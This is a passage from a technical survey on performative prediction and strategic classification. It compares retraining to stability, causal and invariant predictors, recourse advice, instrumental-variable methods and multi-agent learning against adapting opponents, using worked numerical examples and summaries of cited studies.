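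Mixtures avoid this obstacle, but the no-regret method may need a great many deployments. Farina and Perdomo's follow-up points out that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day and still be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their faster method has two stages:

1. After each deployment, the learner uses the average gradient to discard the part of the parameter space that contains no improvement on the data just collected. It continues until no alternative is noticeably better than every deployed model on that model's own data.
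2. The learner then computes weights for the deployed models, without further deployments, so that no alternative is noticeably better on average.

In the threshold example, the first stage resembles repeated halving. Deploying 1/2 produces the outcome 1, so the learner tries a higher prediction, 3/4. That produces 0, so the learner moves lower, to 5/8, 9/16, 17/32 and 33/64. An equal mixture of 1/2 and 33/64 has a gap of about 0.008 after these six deployments, whereas fitting to all past data still leaves a gap of 0.025 after 100.

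For a model with d parameters and a permitted gap of ε, the number of deployments needed is roughly proportional to d × log(1/ε). Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when ε is below 1/d. Adding parameters therefore increases the number of deployments much faster than narrowing the gap does. At a few dozen deployments a year, a model with 1,000 parameters would take decades.

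They also show that the learner can stop randomizing if ρ is at most 1, because the average of the parameters in the mixtures their method finds is then itself a stable model. This holds even at ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining may alternate forever. Averaging does not help in the threshold example, where the average of 1/2 and 0.51 produces only the outcome 0.

### What a good fit to induced data leaves out

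Stability has an advantage when the response changes the outcome's mechanism. In the school example, retraining led to a coefficient that was right for the data that resulted from using it, and the learner did not need to know that the school was moving teaching time. But a stable model can be very inaccurate, because it only has to be the best fit to the data that result from its own use, and outcomes in those data may be hard to predict.

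Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability θ that a bank will survive the year, and depositors' reactions make the true probability 0.1 + 0.8θ. Under squared error, ρ is 0.8, so the convergence theorem applies and retraining converges to the only stable forecast, 0.5. That forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest of any forecast, while a forecast of 0 or 1 would have an expected squared error of 0.1.

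This example also shows that accuracy is different from welfare. The forecasts 0 and 1 are both optimal and equally accurate, but the bank has a 10 per cent chance of surviving after a forecast of 0 and a 90 per cent chance after a forecast of 1. In the hospital example, the optimal prediction of 1/2 leaves everybody untreated and ill. Near-stable mixtures leave about half of the patients ill. Always predicting 1 would keep them all well, but it has the largest possible error.

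In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) object to retraining systems that warn of a risk so that somebody will prevent it, because a successful warning makes its own prediction false. In their simulated example, a first model warns about the people at highest risk, and bad outcomes become much rarer. A second model, trained on the resulting data, learns that these people are rarely harmed, so it doesn't warn about them and the bad outcomes return.

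Boeken and colleagues propose predicting what would happen if the system were not in use, which can't be observed directly in data collected after deployment. If experiments are impossible, their method needs variables, such as the treatment a patient received, that are recorded both with and without the system and screen off its effect on the outcome. Given these variables, the outcome must have the same distribution whether or not the system is in use. This is an invariance assumption, so their correction still relies partly on what stability was supposed to replace.

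The two guarantees also cover different changes. An invariant predictor stays correct throughout a set of environments, including those for which the learner has no data. A stable model is suited to one distribution map, and the learner may have to deploy other models first to find it. In the score example, suppose manipulation becomes twice as easy, so students shift their scores by 8w. With the previously stable weight of 0.295, the error rises from 0.705 to 1.07, while the parent predictor's error stays at 1. The learner could retrain, but the original guarantee doesn't cover its losses in the meantime.

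### When causal prediction is also stable

Kulynych connects the two approaches by arguing that a causal predictor can be performatively stable in one causal model of deployment. Suppose a learner deploys a predictor that uses the outcome's causal parents, and people respond by changing those parents. If the outcome still has the same distribution given its parents, refitting on the new data gives the same predictor.

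This argument requires that the response leave the outcome's distribution unchanged given the features the learner uses, and that the learner refit on those same features. In the student example, the parent predictor gives the test score no weight, so nobody manipulates the score. A learner who then refits on both features finds that the score is informative and gives it a weight of 0.5, which restarts the manipulation. The parent predictor is therefore stable among predictors that use study alone, but not among all predictors.

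The third condition is that the model can represent the true relation. Suppose the outcome is the square of its only cause, but the learner fits a straight line through the origin. If the cause is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the best slope is 1.8. If people respond by raising the cause to 2 or 3, the best slope becomes about 2.7, although the causal mechanism hasn't changed.

One version of Kulynych's abstract refers to features that form a Markov blanket of the outcome, while another refers only to features that directly affect it. The two sets differ if some features are effects of the outcome, which matters when agents can manipulate those features. In the score example with shifts of 4w, the blanket contains both study and the score, and the best predictor before deployment gives the score a weight of 0.5. Refitting after students respond reduces that weight to 1/6.

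*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* studies a setting where the prediction itself affects the outcome, as in the school example, so the response does change the outcome's distribution. Predicting from causes is then not enough for stability. The learner must also find a coefficient that accounts for the effect of its own predictions.

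## Do responses change only the features, or the outcome too?

The four views make different assumptions about whether agents will game the features, improve the outcome or change the mechanism behind it. To choose between the views, a learner has to know what agents are doing, and the features alone may not show it.

### Strategic classification

Moritz Hardt and co-authors introduced *strategic classification* in 2016 as a game in which responses never change outcomes. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) explains that the learner announces a classifier f, and agents who know f then choose which features to present. An agent who moves from features x to x′ receives f(x′) − c(x, x′), where c is the cost of the move. The *best response* is the x′ that maximizes this difference. The learner looks for the classifier that makes the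 fewest errors after all agents have responded, measured against their original outcomes.

Suppose that a student is qualified with at least 10 points of knowledge and that an honest test score equals knowledge. Passing adds 1 to the student's utility, and each point added to the score without learning more subtracts 0.5, so students will add at most 2 points. If the pass mark is 10, everybody who starts at 8 or above passes, including many who are not qualified. A pass mark of 12 excludes the unqualified students, because only students who start at 10 or above will reach it. But qualified students who start below 12 then lose utility by inflating their scores to get a result they already deserved.

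The cost in this example is *separable*, meaning it is the price of the new features minus the price of the old ones. Hardt and co-authors proved that a learner can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier when costs are separable, but that learning one can be impossible for general costs.

Now suppose that students gain the extra points by learning the material. With a pass mark of 10, those who start between 8 and 10 study until they are qualified, and the classifier makes no errors. With a pass mark of 12, the classifier still makes no errors, but these students cannot reach the mark and so have no reason to study. The stricter mark is a sensible defence against gaming, but when students respond by learning, it leaves fewer of them qualified without reducing errors.

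### Rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) define the improvement a classifier causes as the average outcome after agents respond minus the average outcome before. If the difference is positive, the classifier incentivizes improvement; otherwise, it incentivizes gaming. Because the definition uses averages, a classifier can count as incentivizing improvement even if some agents game it.

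A classifier built on effects of the outcome can encourage real improvement as well as gaming. Miller and colleagues show this with the three-variable model from the student example, where study (X1) raises knowledge (Y) and knowledge raises the test score (X2). Suppose the prediction equals the test score, and raising the score by one point takes a student 0.625 units of effort on its own, but only 0.5 if the student also studies half a unit more. Students then do both, and their knowledge rises by 0.5. If study and test preparation competed for the same hours instead, students would study less and their knowledge would fall. The effect of a classifier thus depends on how much effort agents' responses take, as well as on the causal graph.

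Improvement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. At the same costs, the best predictor of knowledge from the score alone is 2/3 of the score. Deploying it leads students to raise their scores by 2/3 of a unit and their study by 1/3, so predictions rise by 4/9 while knowledge rises by only 1/3. The parent predictor would lead them to study 1.25 units more, and its predictions would rise by the same amount as their knowledge, but its mean squared error is larger, at 1 compared with about 0.68.

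The main theorem of Miller and colleagues concerns methods for designing classifiers. Suppose somebody had a method that takes any data distribution and any cost function and returns a classifier that incentivizes improvement, or reports that none exists. The same method would reveal the direction of causal arrows:

1. Take two variables joined by an arrow of unknown direction, such as a programmer's skill and contributions to open-source software.
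2. Treat skill as the outcome. Make changes to contributions free, and make every other change cost more than any prediction is worth.
3. Ask the method for a classifier that incentivizes improvement.
4. If contributing builds skill, some change in contributions raises average skill. A classifier can reward that change, so the method returns one. If skill leads people to contribute, no change in contributions affects skill, and the method has to report failure.

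One such question for each arrow settles the direction of them all. Observational data alone generally cannot do this, so no method can solve the design problem from observational data alone. (The proof assumes that some change in each cause would raise the average of its effect. This fails if, for example, the cause affects only how widely the effect varies.)

A learner cannot avoid the difficulty by starting from a convenient cost function. Several studies assume that a change costs more the more it raises the outcome, and costs nothing if it does not raise it. Miller and colleagues show that anyone who could construct such a cost function from data could again use it to infer the direction of the causal arrows.

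The theorem is about methods that work in every case. An employer who already knows that a training course builds skill can reward people for taking it without solving any general problem, and one who doesn't know can run an experiment. Miller and colleagues say that they have not proved a hardness result, since causal modelling faces only the usual limits on what data can identify. But the theorem weakens a common argument for invariant predictors, that they encourage improvement automatically, because they do so only if the learner has already found out which features are causes.

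### Causal and non-causal features together

A learner who cares only about accuracy has a different problem, because any change in the outcome, good or bad, can cause errors. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) study this problem in *Causal Strategic Classification*. They divide the observed features into causal features, which affect the outcome, and correlative features, which don't affect it but carry information about other causes that the learner cannot observe.

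If the classifier uses only causal features, and these are independent of the unobserved causes, agents' responses change how common each combination of features is but not the distribution of outcomes given the features. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. The result restates the parent predictor's guarantee and depends on the same independence condition.

If the classifier uses only correlative features, people keep their old outcomes when their features change. In the pass-mark example, everyone with a score of 10 was qualified at first. Once students game a pass mark of 10, the people with that score include everyone who started between 8 and 10. This changes both the distribution of scores and the distribution of outcomes given the score. However, a learner who knows the original data distribution and the agents' costs can calculate both changes in advance.

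When some features cause the outcome and others only reflect its causes, a response can change both the outcome and how well the features predict it. Suppose knowledge depends on study and talent, and a puzzle test reflects talent. A student who studies more and also practises puzzles gains knowledge from the study, but the practice makes them look more talented than they are. The learner should give full credit for the extra study and discount the higher puzzle score, but it observes only the final value of each. Horowitz and Rosenfeld derive a factor that measures how far the relation between features and outcome departs from covariate shift. It compares how common particular final features are among people with a given value of the unobserved causes to how common those features are overall.

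They also propose a learning method. It estimates how the outcome depends on the features, predicts how people will respond to a candidate classifier and what outcomes will result, and chooses the classifier that would be most accurate after both features and outcomes change. It then retrains on the data produced by its earlier versions. An optional term rewards classifiers that lead people towards feature values with little data, so that the learner can collect data on the outcomes there.

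Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested the method on public data about card fraud and spam over 10 rounds of training. They simulated the responses, with costs that led about half of the people to change their features in the first round. They also wrote the rule that determined how outcomes changed.

| Method | Accuracy, card fraud | Net share of outcomes improved | Accuracy, spam | Net share of outcomes improved |
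|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 0.3% | 75.4% | 0.4% |
| Retrains on the latest data | 75.8% | 0.5% | 77.2% | −2.1% |
| Anticipates changes in features only | 78.4% | 0.8% | 84.0% | −7.2% |
| Anticipates changes in features and outcomes, with exploration | 87.8% | 12.2% | 92.7% | 3.1% |

In the spam data, the researchers altered one causal feature so that increasing it helped within the range of the original data but did harm beyond it. The method that accounted only for changes in features led people into the harmful range. Its expected accuracy was 91.2 per cent, but its actual accuracy was 84.0 per cent. A method that retrained on causal features alone, the closest to an invariant predictor, became more accurate over the rounds but gained much less than the full method, which could also use the correlative features.

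Outcomes improved, but people did not end up better off. In the card fraud data, their average benefit minus the cost of their changes was 0.25 with the method that ignored responses and −0.65 with the most accurate method, which led many more people to make changes.

Because the researchers wrote the rule that changed the outcomes, these experiments measure what a learner gains by anticipating such changes, not how often they occur. The method tolerates some ignorance about causes. Accuracy fell slowly as the researchers mislabelled more features, and even with every label wrong, it was no lower than that of the method that anticipated only changes in features. Dropping the same features reduced accuracy much more.

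### One feature, several hidden actions

Sorting features into causal and non-causal ones assumes that every change in a feature has the same kind of effect on the outcome. Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, object that people often cannot change an observed feature directly, but only through actions the learner doesn't see. For example, a student can raise an exam score by studying or by paying somebody else to sit the exam.

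In their model, a person who cheats takes on the features of a qualified person, and the learner catches cheats with a fixed probability. A person who tries to improve succeeds with another fixed probability. Suppose half of all students are qualified, and 80 per cent of the qualified and 20 per cent of the others get a high score. Then 80 per cent of students with high scores are qualified. If every unqualified student hires a qualified stand-in and nobody is caught, 80 per cent of all students get a high score, and half of these are qualified. If they all study successfully instead, 80 per cent of all students again get a high score, but all of these are qualified. The distribution of scores is the same in both cases, so a learner who sees only scores cannot tell them apart.

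Raising the pass mark doesn't reliably reduce cheating. Xie and colleagues prove that if the probability of successful study and the probability of catching a cheat add up to 1 or more, the share of people who cheat keeps rising with the pass mark. When almost nobody can pass, studying loses its advantage over cheating. If the two probabilities add up to less than 1, the share first rises and then falls as the pass mark goes up.

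Causal models can handle this objection by including the hidden actions as variables. Studying then affects the score through knowledge, while hiring a stand-in affects it directly. But the objection does show that the distinction between gaming and improvement must apply to actions, not features.

The consequences are more serious for invariant predictors. Their guarantee requires that agents cannot act on the outcome except through causes the learner observes. In the three-variable example, suppose the learner sees the test score but not the hours of study. It predicts knowledge as 2/3 of the score, with a mean squared error of 2/3. If all students raise their scores by 3 points through study, their knowledge rises by 3 but the prediction rises by only 2, so the mean squared error grows to 1.67. If they cheat instead, the prediction still rises by 2 but their knowledge doesn't change, and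 the error grows to 4.67. The underprediction from study and the overprediction from cheating cancel only if cheating accounts for exactly a third of the rise. The score is therefore not an invariant set under either action, and the learner cannot tell from the average score alone whether its predictions have become too high or too low.

### Advice that stops working when people follow it

Applicants rejected by a classifier may be told what to change before they reapply. This advice, called *recourse*, deliberately prompts responses to the classifier. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) ask whether recourse still leads to acceptance after the learner refits its model to data that include people who followed the advice.

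They compare three kinds of advice for rejected applicants. A *counterfactual explanation* is the set of features closest to the applicant's own that the current model would accept. *Causal recourse* is the easiest action likely to lead to acceptance, given how changing one feature affects others. *Improvement-focused recourse* is the easiest action likely to make the applicant actually qualified. The first two may recommend changing an effect of the outcome, such as activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, which applicants for a programming job can inflate with automatic tools. If many do so, the refitted model gives that activity less weight and may reject them again.

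The advice can fail even if it concerns only causes. In an example from König and colleagues, half the applicants have a degree. Applicants also differ in a hidden trait, autonomy, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one if it is above 0.55. All applicants with a degree are active on GitHub, but among those without one, only the qualified are. The model accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. It therefore accepts everyone with a degree, of whom 55 per cent are qualified, and everyone without a degree who is active on GitHub. It rejects the rest, who have no degree and whose autonomy is at most 0.55.

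Suppose the rejected applicants all get a degree. The degree makes those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 qualified, but they are only 18 per cent of the group. If the new graduates supply 20 per cent of the data for the next model, the share of qualified people among active applicants with a degree falls from 55 to 43 per cent. The refitted model then rejects all of these applicants, including those who had a degree from the start. An adviser who relied on the average effect of a degree would have expected 55 per cent of the new graduates to be qualified.

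The relation changed because the old model used GitHub activity, an effect of the outcome, to decide who needed advice, so the people who then got a degree were not typical in their autonomy. A model that used only the degree would have rejected everyone without one, and 55 per cent of them would have qualified after getting it, so the advice would have stayed valid. But that model is less accurate, classifying 55 per cent of the original applicants correctly, compared with 77.5 per cent for the model that also uses GitHub activity. The stable-blanket guarantee doesn't cover this case either, because it excludes agents who change a cause after seeing how the system reacted to an effect.

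König and colleagues prove that advice limited to causes stays valid if either of two further conditions holds. The first is that the unobserved influences are drawn again before the person reapplies, as when a patient's mood differs from day to day. The second is that the features carry the same information about these influences before and after the change, as in many linear models.

In experiments on five kinds of simulated data and one model fitted to college admission data, researchers made effects easier to change than causes. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse therefore recommended changing the effect. In the college model, refitting the model reduced the acceptance rate of people who had followed this advice by nearly 80 per cent. People who followed improvement-focused recourse kept their acceptance rate in all six settings, including some that the theory doesn't cover.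 Each setting had only one cause and one effect, and the researchers knew or assumed the causal graph, which an ordinary lender or employer would first have to find.

### Credit records, monitored driving and help for students

The clearest real case of gaming is the sale of places on other people's credit card accounts. US credit records include accounts that a person can use but isn't liable for, and scoring models have traditionally treated these authorized-user accounts like the person's own. Companies charge applicants $1,000 to $2,000 to be added to a stranger's old account in good standing. This improves the applicant's record without making them more likely to repay a loan.

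Kühne and colleagues report estimates from a 2013 study by Kenneth Brevoort, Robert Avery and Glenn Canner. Adding one such account moves 28 per cent of subprime borrowers, who have poor credit records, and 35 per cent of near-prime borrowers, whose records are somewhat better, into a higher credit-quality segment. These estimates measure how far the score can be moved, not how many people buy a place or how many buyers later default.

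A predictor that ignored authorized-user accounts would be unaffected by this trade. According to the same study, leaving them out makes no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy, but significantly reduces accuracy for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own. In 2007, the score developer FICO announced that its next model would exclude the accounts. It was then warned that this might break a rule requiring lenders to consider accounts shared with a spouse, and credit records do not show which authorized users are spouses. FICO reduced the weight of the accounts instead. An invariant predictor would probably have kept its guarantee here but been less accurate for people with short credit histories. FICO's compromise resembles the earlier example of costly score manipulation, where a small weight on a manipulable feature gave a lower error than no weight.

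Monitored driving is harder to classify. Some insurers record how people drive for a limited period and set the premium accordingly. Kühne and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ho Cheung Brian Lee, Xinxin Li and Siyuan Liu, which found that drivers change their behaviour while monitored and that this makes the insurer's predictions worse. Drivers who become more careful presumably have fewer accidents during that period, so their response is an improvement while it lasts, but the insurer wants to predict accidents after the monitoring ends.

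Suppose a driver's annual accident risk, in per cent, equals the number of times they brake hard in a typical week. A driver who normally brakes hard 10 times a week cuts this to 4 while the insurer is monitoring them, then returns to old habits. The insurer predicts a risk of 4 per cent, but the true risk is 10 per cent. The relation between braking and accidents has not changed, so a predictor that used current braking would have stayed correct. The insurer's predictor uses past braking to estimate future braking, and monitoring has changed the relation between the two. Whether a feature counts as a cause can therefore depend on when the learner measures the outcome.

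In Wisconsin public schools, the schools rather than the students act on predictions about who will graduate. Schools often assign extra help to students whose predicted probability of graduating is below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2025 study by Perdomo and other co-authors as evidence that the likelihood of graduation in Wisconsin jumps at the cutoff and is higher just below it than just above. They don't give the size of the jump or its margin of error, so the case is better evidence of how a prediction could change an outcome than of how much it did.

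If the help works, an invariant predictor fails, as it did in the earlier example of a school that moved teaching time. Suppose students below a cutoff of 75 per cent receive help that adds 10 percentage points. A student with a predicted probability of 74 per cent then has a true probability of 84 per cent, while a student at 76 per cent stays at 76. The predictor is wrong about every student who receives help. If the help has no effect, the predictor stays correct. A school that records who was helped can correct the predictor by adding that record as a feature.

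## Can past environments show how agents will respond?

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Suppose the learner wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent's payoffs are the reverse. The learner has data from three past environments, in which the opponent played heads with probability 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Always playing heads was the best policy in all three, earning an average of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 per round.

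If the learner uses this policy against an opponent who adapts, the opponent switches to tails and the learner loses 1 in every round. Choosing heads and tails with equal probability would have earned 0 on average against anyone. The same policy was best in every past environment, but the opponent never reacted to this learner in any of them, so the data don't show that the policy will stay good when an opponent does react. More data of the same kind would not help, because an opponent who plays heads 70 per cent of the time whatever the learner does leaves the same record as one who does so only until the learner becomes predictable.

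How much past environments can show about agents' responses depends on what differed between them. The record would be more useful if the learner's own policy had varied. If opponents had then played heads less often where the learner played it more often, the data would contain evidence of their response.

### What one agent sees when others learn

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The joint transition gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everybody's actions. An agent that ignores the others' actions sees only an average of it:

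- P(next state | state, own action) = the sum, over all combinations of the others' actions, of (the probability that the others choose that combination in this state) × P(next state | state, own action, the others' actions)

Suppose two robots approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. A robot that moves gets through if the other waits, but if both move, they block each other. If the other robot waits 70 per cent of the time, moving succeeds with probability 0.7. If the other robot then learns always to move, that probability falls to 0. The joint transition does not change, since moving still succeeds exactly when the other robot waits. The probability of success changes because it is averaged over the other robot's policy.

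The average stays fixed as long as the other agents' policies do. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses this fact to test Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game liar's poker. The researchers froze Solly's policy and trained new opponents to beat it. Because Solly's policy was frozen, each opponent faced an ordinary single-agent problem, which a small neural network could handle.

A learner that records the others' actions can estimate the joint transition and keep using it after their policies change. But it still has to predict the new policies, and the joint transition contains no information about them.

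### What invariance methods hold fixed

Three methods extend invariance from predictors to policies, and each holds something different fixed. Zhang and colleagues hold everything fixed except the observations, and assume that each observation reveals the underlying state and that each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable. When the second robot learns, the transition the first robot faces changes, so their method doesn't cover the new environment.

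Treating what the second robot has learned as part of the state could restore a fixed transition, but it would break the assumption about observations, because a camera image of the doorway doesn't show what the second robot has learned. Zhang and colleagues warn that without this assumption, the same observation can stand for states with different values, and learning those values may become an ill-posed problem.

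They also derive a bound on the error in a policy's estimated value:

- value error ≤ (reward error + γ × L × transition error) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before, and L measures how steeply values change from state to state. The two errors on the right are the learned model's largest reward and transition errors. If γ is 0.99, L is 1 and the reward model is perfect, a transition error of 0.01 allows a value error of up to 0.99. Once other agents learn, the transition error depends on their new policies, so the learner cannot calculate it from old data.

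Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, instead look for a representation on which a single rule for choosing actions is optimal in every training environment. In one of their tests, a robot has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. After training with red and green keys, the robot did significantly better with keys of other colours, such as grey, under their method than under standard training. Colour has no effect on which actions succeed, so a rule that ignores it can be optimal in every environment.

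The method requires environments to differ only in ways that leave the optimal actions unchanged. The three past environments in matching pennies meet this requirement because heads is best in each, so the method would accept the policy of always playing heads. An adapting opponent then makes tails the best action, which violates the requirement.

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies contextual bandits, in which a learner sees some features, takes an action and receives a reward. Environments may change the distribution of the features, including hidden ones, but not the mechanism that turns features and actions into rewards. The paper applies the idea to dosing the drug warfarin, with patients' genes as hidden features and the continent where the data were collected as a stand-in for the environment.

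A simplified version of their introductory example shows the danger. One action earns U, a hidden feature, and the other earns −U. The rest of the reward is the same for both. In training, the learner observes U plus noise, so it takes the first action when the observation is positive. If U and the noise are normally distributed with variance 1, this policy earns 0.56 more on average than always taking the same action. In a new environment, the observation is −U plus noise, and the same policy earns 0.56 less.

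A policy that ignores this observation avoids the loss. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the invariant policy that performs best in the observed environments does at least as well in every environment as any policy that always takes the same action. Under further conditions, it also has the best worst-case reward of all policies. One of these conditions is that in some environments, the unreliable features carry no information about the hidden ones. If no relevant feature is hidden, invariance is unnecessary and the learner can pool its data.

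This method is less likely to accept a policy wrongly than the one based on optimal actions. In matching pennies, the opponent's coin is a hidden feature, and the distribution of rewards from playing heads differs across the three environments, so the method would find no invariant set. But suppose all three opponents had played heads 70 per cent of the time and differed only in other ways. The rewards would have the same distribution in every environment, and the method would accept the policy with an expected reward of 0.4. An adapting opponent would still reduce that reward to −1.

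The guarantee assumes that any invariance found in the observed environments also holds in unseen ones, which fails when an opponent adapts to the learner. Saengkyongam and colleagues recognize that this assumption requires sufficiently varied environments, but their model lets the features depend only on the environment and not on the learner's policy. An adapting opponent makes the features depend on that policy.

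### An equilibrium without responding agents

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) uses a game to carry out invariant risk minimization, which seeks a representation on which one predictor is best in every training environment. The players are the training environments themselves, although the method's name can suggest agents that respond to the learner. Each environment has its own predictor, and the combined prediction is the average of these predictors' outputs. The training algorithm adjusts one environment's predictor at a time to reduce the combined prediction's error in that environment.

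Ahuja and colleagues prove that the combined predictors at the Nash equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors if adding or rescaling allowed predictors always gives another allowed predictor. For example, suppose there are two schools, each predictor is a single number, and students' average knowledge is 2 in both schools. Then any two numbers that average 2 are an equilibrium, and the combined forecast of 2 is invariant.

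Now suppose average knowledge is 1 in the first school and 3 in the second. The best adjustment for each school brings the combined forecast to that school's average. If the second school's number starts at 0, the algorithm sets the first school's number to 2, the second's to 4, the first's to −2, the second's to 8, and so on without end. No equilibrium exists because no single forecast is best in both schools.

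Sonar and colleagues use the same kind of game to train policies. In both cases the game ends with training and includes nobody who reacts to the deployed model. The equilibrium among training environments is a way to compute an invariant predictor, and it doesn't describe how agents with their own payoffs behave, as the equilibria of the entry and job market games did.

### Experiments with partners and opponents who adapt

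*NestRL* (2026) tests how systems trained with fixed partners perform with adapting ones, using teams that prepare recipes together. Existing methods succeeded 95 per cent of the time with partners who did not adapt, but performed significantly worse with adapting partners they had not met in training. The proposed alternative trains agents with partners who adapt to them. It succeeded 77 per cent of the time on average with adapting partners who could prepare different recipes, significantly more often than the existing methods. The two percentages come from different tests, so their difference does not measure how much adaptation by partners reduces success.

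In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained on the repeated prisoner's dilemma against many fixed strategies learned to identify the strategy they faced and play the best response to it within the same game. The researchers then kept one such agent's way of learning fixed and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, which means making cooperation the first agent's best response while keeping the larger share of the gains. The first agent could adapt, but its training had not prepared it for an opponent that exploited how it adapted.

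Training against other learners can make a policy harder to exploit, but it does not prevent exploitation. In two-player experiments described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers froze each trained policy and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. A policy trained for a single player was easier to exploit than almost all policies from two-player methods. Yet exploiters still succeeded about 94 per cent of the time against a policy from league training, in which an agent practises against a pool of opponents. This is a severe test, because a real opponent would usually have less time to practise and would face a policy that keeps changing.

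Many designs still leave out adaptation by other agents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that learns to exploit weak play, and calls non-adapting flawed opponents a standard assumption. The program trained against hand-written weak players that did not adapt, but also against frozen earlier versions of itself that could react to previous hands.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) instead trains an agent to find out whether its partner can adapt. Some training partners follow one fixed convention, and others can switch between several. The agent learns to probe what its partner can do and to steer it towards the best convention it can follow. These agents did better than agents from existing methods when paired with test partners compatible with several conventions.

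### Publishing rules to see how people respond

A learner can also probe a whole population by deploying different models and comparing the responses. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, use this procedure to find the decision rule that improves outcomes most. Each rule weights every visible feature. People choose actions that may change several features at once, including hidden ones, and the burden of an action grows with the square of the effort.

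Under these assumptions, the average improvement is a linear function of the weights. The learner can therefore measure this function in d + 1 rounds, where d is the number of visible features. No feature counts in the first round, and then each visible feature counts alone in one round. The learner can instead test all d + 1 weightings at the same time on separate groups of people. It doesn't need to know which actions people can take or how many features are hidden.

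Shavit and colleagues illustrate their setting with a car insurer that sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. In the example, only the licence and defensive driving reduce accident costs, each by 1 per unit. One unit of effort spent on buying a new car also adds 2 units of defensive driving, because owners protect their investment. One unit spent on learning to ride a motorcycle earns the licence but removes 2 units of defensive driving, because riders become more reckless.

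| Rule published | Response | Reduction in accident costs |
|---|---|---|
| No feature counts | none | 0 |
| Only car ownership counts | customers buy new cars | 2 |
| Only the minivan counts | none, as neither action changes it | 0 |
| Only the licence counts | customers learn to ride motorcycles | −1 |

The insurer can calculate the best rule from these four rounds. If the squares of the weights can sum to at most 1, the best rule gives car ownership a weight of about 0.89 and the licence about −0.45, which reduces accident costs by 2.24. An insurer that rewarded only visible causes would reward the licence and increase accident costs. The parent predictor's guarantee doesn't apply here, because people's actions also change a cause that the insurer cannot see.

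This procedure avoids the obstacle Miller and colleagues identified, because their theorem concerns learners who have only observational data. However, it measures the effect of each rule on outcomes without isolating the effect of each feature. Shavit and colleagues show that a learner can also recover the features' effects if all the features are visible and if the actions open to people, together with natural differences between them, move the features in every direction.

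The learner's predictions are less accurate while it experiments with different rules. These experiments are most practical when outcomes arrive quickly. A lender can soon see who misses a payment, but an employer may wait years to see who does well in a career. The procedure also assumes that new people arrive in each round.

### Using past rules as instruments

A learner may not need new experiments if it has already used different rules. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, show how to use this variation when applicants' hidden background affects both their features and their outcomes. An *instrument* is a variable that changes the features, affects the outcome only through them, and is unrelated to the hidden background. A deployed rule can meet all three conditions if the learner chooses it independently of who is about to apply.

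Suppose a student's hours of study are the sum of the weight the rule gives to study, a family advantage H, and a random term, where H and the random term each have variance 1. Knowledge equals 0.5 times hours of study, plus 0.8H and noise. If H is hidden, a regression of knowledge on study gives a slope of 0.9 per hour instead of 0.5, because students who study more also tend to have more advantaged families.

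Comparing groups that faced different rules gives the correct effect of study on knowledge, since family advantage was the same on average in both groups. Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 increases average study by 0.2 and average knowledge by 0.1, so the effect is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. *Two-stage least squares*, the method Harris and colleagues use, extends this calculation to many features and rules.

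One test of the instrumental estimate used data based on the admission records of 1,000 students. In the constructed data, high school grades affected college grades, but scores on the SAT, a standardized admission test, did not. Applicants' backgrounds affected all three. In ordinary regression, an extra 100 SAT points wrongly appeared to raise college grade average by about 0.05 points, and more data did not remove this error. The instrumental estimate approached the true value over 5,000 rounds.

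The estimate improves faster when the rules vary more. If the learner varies its weights at random, the error bound is proportional to 1/(σ²√T), where σ² is the variance of each weight and T is the number of rounds. With half the variance, the learner needs four times as many rounds to reach the same bound. Even with long records, a learner that has always used nearly the same rule has learned little about the effects of the features.

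The insurance example violates the second condition for an instrument, because the published rule changes how defensively people drive, and this affects accidents without passing through any visible feature. The method would estimate an effect of 2 for car ownership and −1 for the licence, while the true effects are 0 and 1. Harris and colleagues therefore limit their method to cases where people cannot change the hidden traits in response to the rule, such as family background.

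They also assume that outcomes and rules are linear, and that people know the rule and respond rationally at a quadratic cost. They say users must check these assumptions in each application before relying on the estimates. Rival learners can also break the third condition. If a competing university changes its admission rule whenever this one does, comparing applicants before and after the change measures the combined effect of both changes.

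### When the prediction changes the outcome

A learner whose predictions affect outcomes needs another kind of variation. In the school example, the school moved teaching time away from students with high predictions, and knowledge was X1 + e − 0.4·f(X), where X1 is study and f(X) is the prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* quantifies the error from ignoring such an effect. If the effect is linear with strength α and a model is fitted while one predictor is deployed, replacing that predictor with another raises the model's mean squared error by α² times the mean squared difference between the old and new predictions. At α = −0.4, replacing 0.6·X1 with X1 adds 0.026 to the error, and deploying X1 where there were no predictions adds 0.16.

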